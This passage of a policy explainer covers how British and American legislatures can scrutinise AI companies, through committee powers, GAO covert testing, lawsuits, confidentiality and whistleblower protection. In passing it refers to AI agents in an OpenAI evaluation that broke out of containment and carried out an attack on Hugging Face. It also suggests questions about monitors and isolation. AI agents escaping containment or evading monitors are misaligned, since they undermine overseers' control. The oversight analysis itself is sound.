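Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a legislature can have one examined without anyone's permission, but it cannot have the model withdrawn if the results are bad. The committee was particularly worried about Chinese developers' models because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

The government's formal response is due by 18 January 2027, if ministers keep to the two-month convention. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already rejected compulsory independent testing. In October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced plans to keep its inquiry open, track commitments and return to unanswered questions. Ordinary inquiries effectively end with the government's response, so a minister who makes a vague promise rarely has to explain it later to the same members.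 The committee also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A treaty is slow, but members had just written that most leading developers were beyond British jurisdiction.

### Congress: letters, a closed briefing and undercover tests

OpenAI is an American company, so Congress can order it to hand over information that a British committee can only request. Senators wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and on 16 September the Senate held a closed briefing on AI.

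The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee has authorised. A misleading reply to such an investigation could therefore be a crime, but the same reply to a letter from senators writing on their own behalf generally is not.

A closed briefing on a break-in is easier to justify than the closed forums of 2023 were, because a public account of how the agents got in could help somebody else do the same. But as with the forums, voters can't tell whether anyone asked a hard question.

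The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested chatbots covertly, which requires no cooperation from companies. It has used this method on government services for years. When its investigators applied for subsidised health insurance for 2014 under invented identities, the federal marketplace approved 11 of 12 applications. The results of such tests are hard to dispute because the organisation doesn't know it is being tested and so has no reason to behave better than usual.

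The method also suits the GAO's legal position. The office has a right to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see those of private companies, whereas anyone can open an account with a chatbot. However, testers see only what a customer sees. They can find out whether a released chatbot gives harmful answers, but not what the company knew about those answers or what its unreleased models do. Undercover users would never have come across the July agents, which were in a test that no customer could see.

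Hearings are planned for January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Members will then be able to question companies about evidence that the companies did not supply. In 2023, senators relied mostly on executives' descriptions of their own safety work, apart from a few experiments such as Marsha Blackburn's request for a country song.

### How far can a committee compel an AI company?

British committees have powers over people and documents inside the country. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists requiring documents and examining witnesses among that committee's powers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee has more power over it than over the other three companies that testified in October.

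In November 2018 the Commons digital committee used these powers to get internal documents belonging to Facebook, an American company whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to testify. The committee was investigating Facebook when it learned that Ted Kramer, an American businessman suing the company in California, was visiting London with documents he had obtained through the lawsuit. It ordered Kramer to hand them over, and the Commons' Serjeant at Arms took the order to his hotel. Members published about 250 pages in December, although a Californian court had sealed them.

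That success depended on luck, because Kramer happened to have the papers with him when he travelled. Three days after the seizure became public, Facebook sent Richard Allan, a policy executive, to answer questions from members of nine parliaments beside an empty chair for Zuckerberg. Allan was also a member of the House of Lords, as is Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness in 2026. Commons committees cannot compel members of either House to attend, so the committee could not have forced Booth-Smith to come back. Anthropic may well have sent him for other reasons, since he used to be Rishi Sunak's chief of staff and knows Westminster well.

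A lawsuit may again reveal more than a committee. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In a civil case each side can demand the other's internal documents, and a judge can punish a refusal. Legislators could read whatever comes out at trial, though the parties may settle first. The suit also gives OpenAI's lawyers good reason to keep executives' public answers short.

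Trade secrecy is less of a legal obstacle than companies and ministers sometimes imply. According to *Erskine May*, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, a witness cannot refuse to answer a committee's question on the grounds that they promised confidentiality. Committees can protect confidential evidence by hearing it in private. Congress can also demand commercially sensitive documents, and its committees decide for themselves whether to respect most legal claims of privilege. The British government, not a company, refused to give Parliament details of AISI's tests.

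### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have some good reasons to say little. A full report on a security failure can help the next attacker. Test questions lose their value once public, because later models may learn the answers in training. Competitors can work out a lot about a model's design from detailed results, and rivals in other countries face no matching duty to disclose. Voluntary cooperation also arguably reveals more than compulsion, since engineers who want to help testers will point out things that a lawyer answering a legal demand would leave out.

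These reasons justify telling a regulator or a committee in private, but not keeping the information from everyone. They hardly apply to basic facts such as how many incidents a company had last year, how long each one lasted and whether it affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can survive being open about a failure, as METR's detailed account of the agents' conduct did not reveal how to build the model.

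AI companies have often said they would accept binding rules. Sam Altman asked Congress for licences in 2023 but later changed his mind. Anthropic endorsed California's law in September 2025, while OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as complying if they already followed federal or European arrangements. The rules that companies endorse most readily require them to publish their own safety plans and reports. Under the business committee's list, outsiders would verify those reports, and the government could act when it disagreed with them. A company that supports publishing its own reports may not support these further powers, so a legislator learns little by asking only whether it favours regulation.

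### What a whistleblower risks

Current employees are best able to fill these gaps, but most of the insiders who have spoken to legislators had already left. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, when his shares were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the practice that May, after the press revealed it.

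In Britain, nobody can sue over what a witness tells a parliamentary committee, and an 1892 act makes it a crime to punish someone for giving such evidence. These protections may not help a researcher who testifies by video from California, because American courts are not bound by British parliamentary privilege.

Workers who go to an MP in private have less certain protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal duty and dangers to health and safety. Without an AI law, releasing a poorly tested model may not breach any duty, so an employee would have to show that it endangered somebody. Safety rules for frontier AI would therefore protect more whistleblowers, even if they included no provisions on whistleblowing.

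A company can dispute testimony from memory more easily than its own documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and the financial regulator thousands of pages of internal research in 2021, and senators could quote the company's own findings back to it. Koopman reports Kokotajlo's and Adler's recollections, which OpenAI can answer by saying that things have changed.

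### What members need to know first

The House of Commons Library, which provides impartial research for MPs, published an introductory briefing the day before the October hearing. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explained that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The briefing suited members new to the subject, but one day would have left them little time to prepare questions about agents, containment and monitoring.

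Committees can also appoint specialist advisers, and a good one could have used METR's account to draft questions for OpenAI. These could have covered how many people were watching the agents during the evaluation, whether any automated monitor raised an alarm and whether anyone switched it off, and which of the company's other tests used the same isolation. A policy executive would probably have had to take most of these questions away and answer in writing. Written answers from the engineers who ran the evaluation would have been more useful to the committee than another fifteen minutes with the executive.
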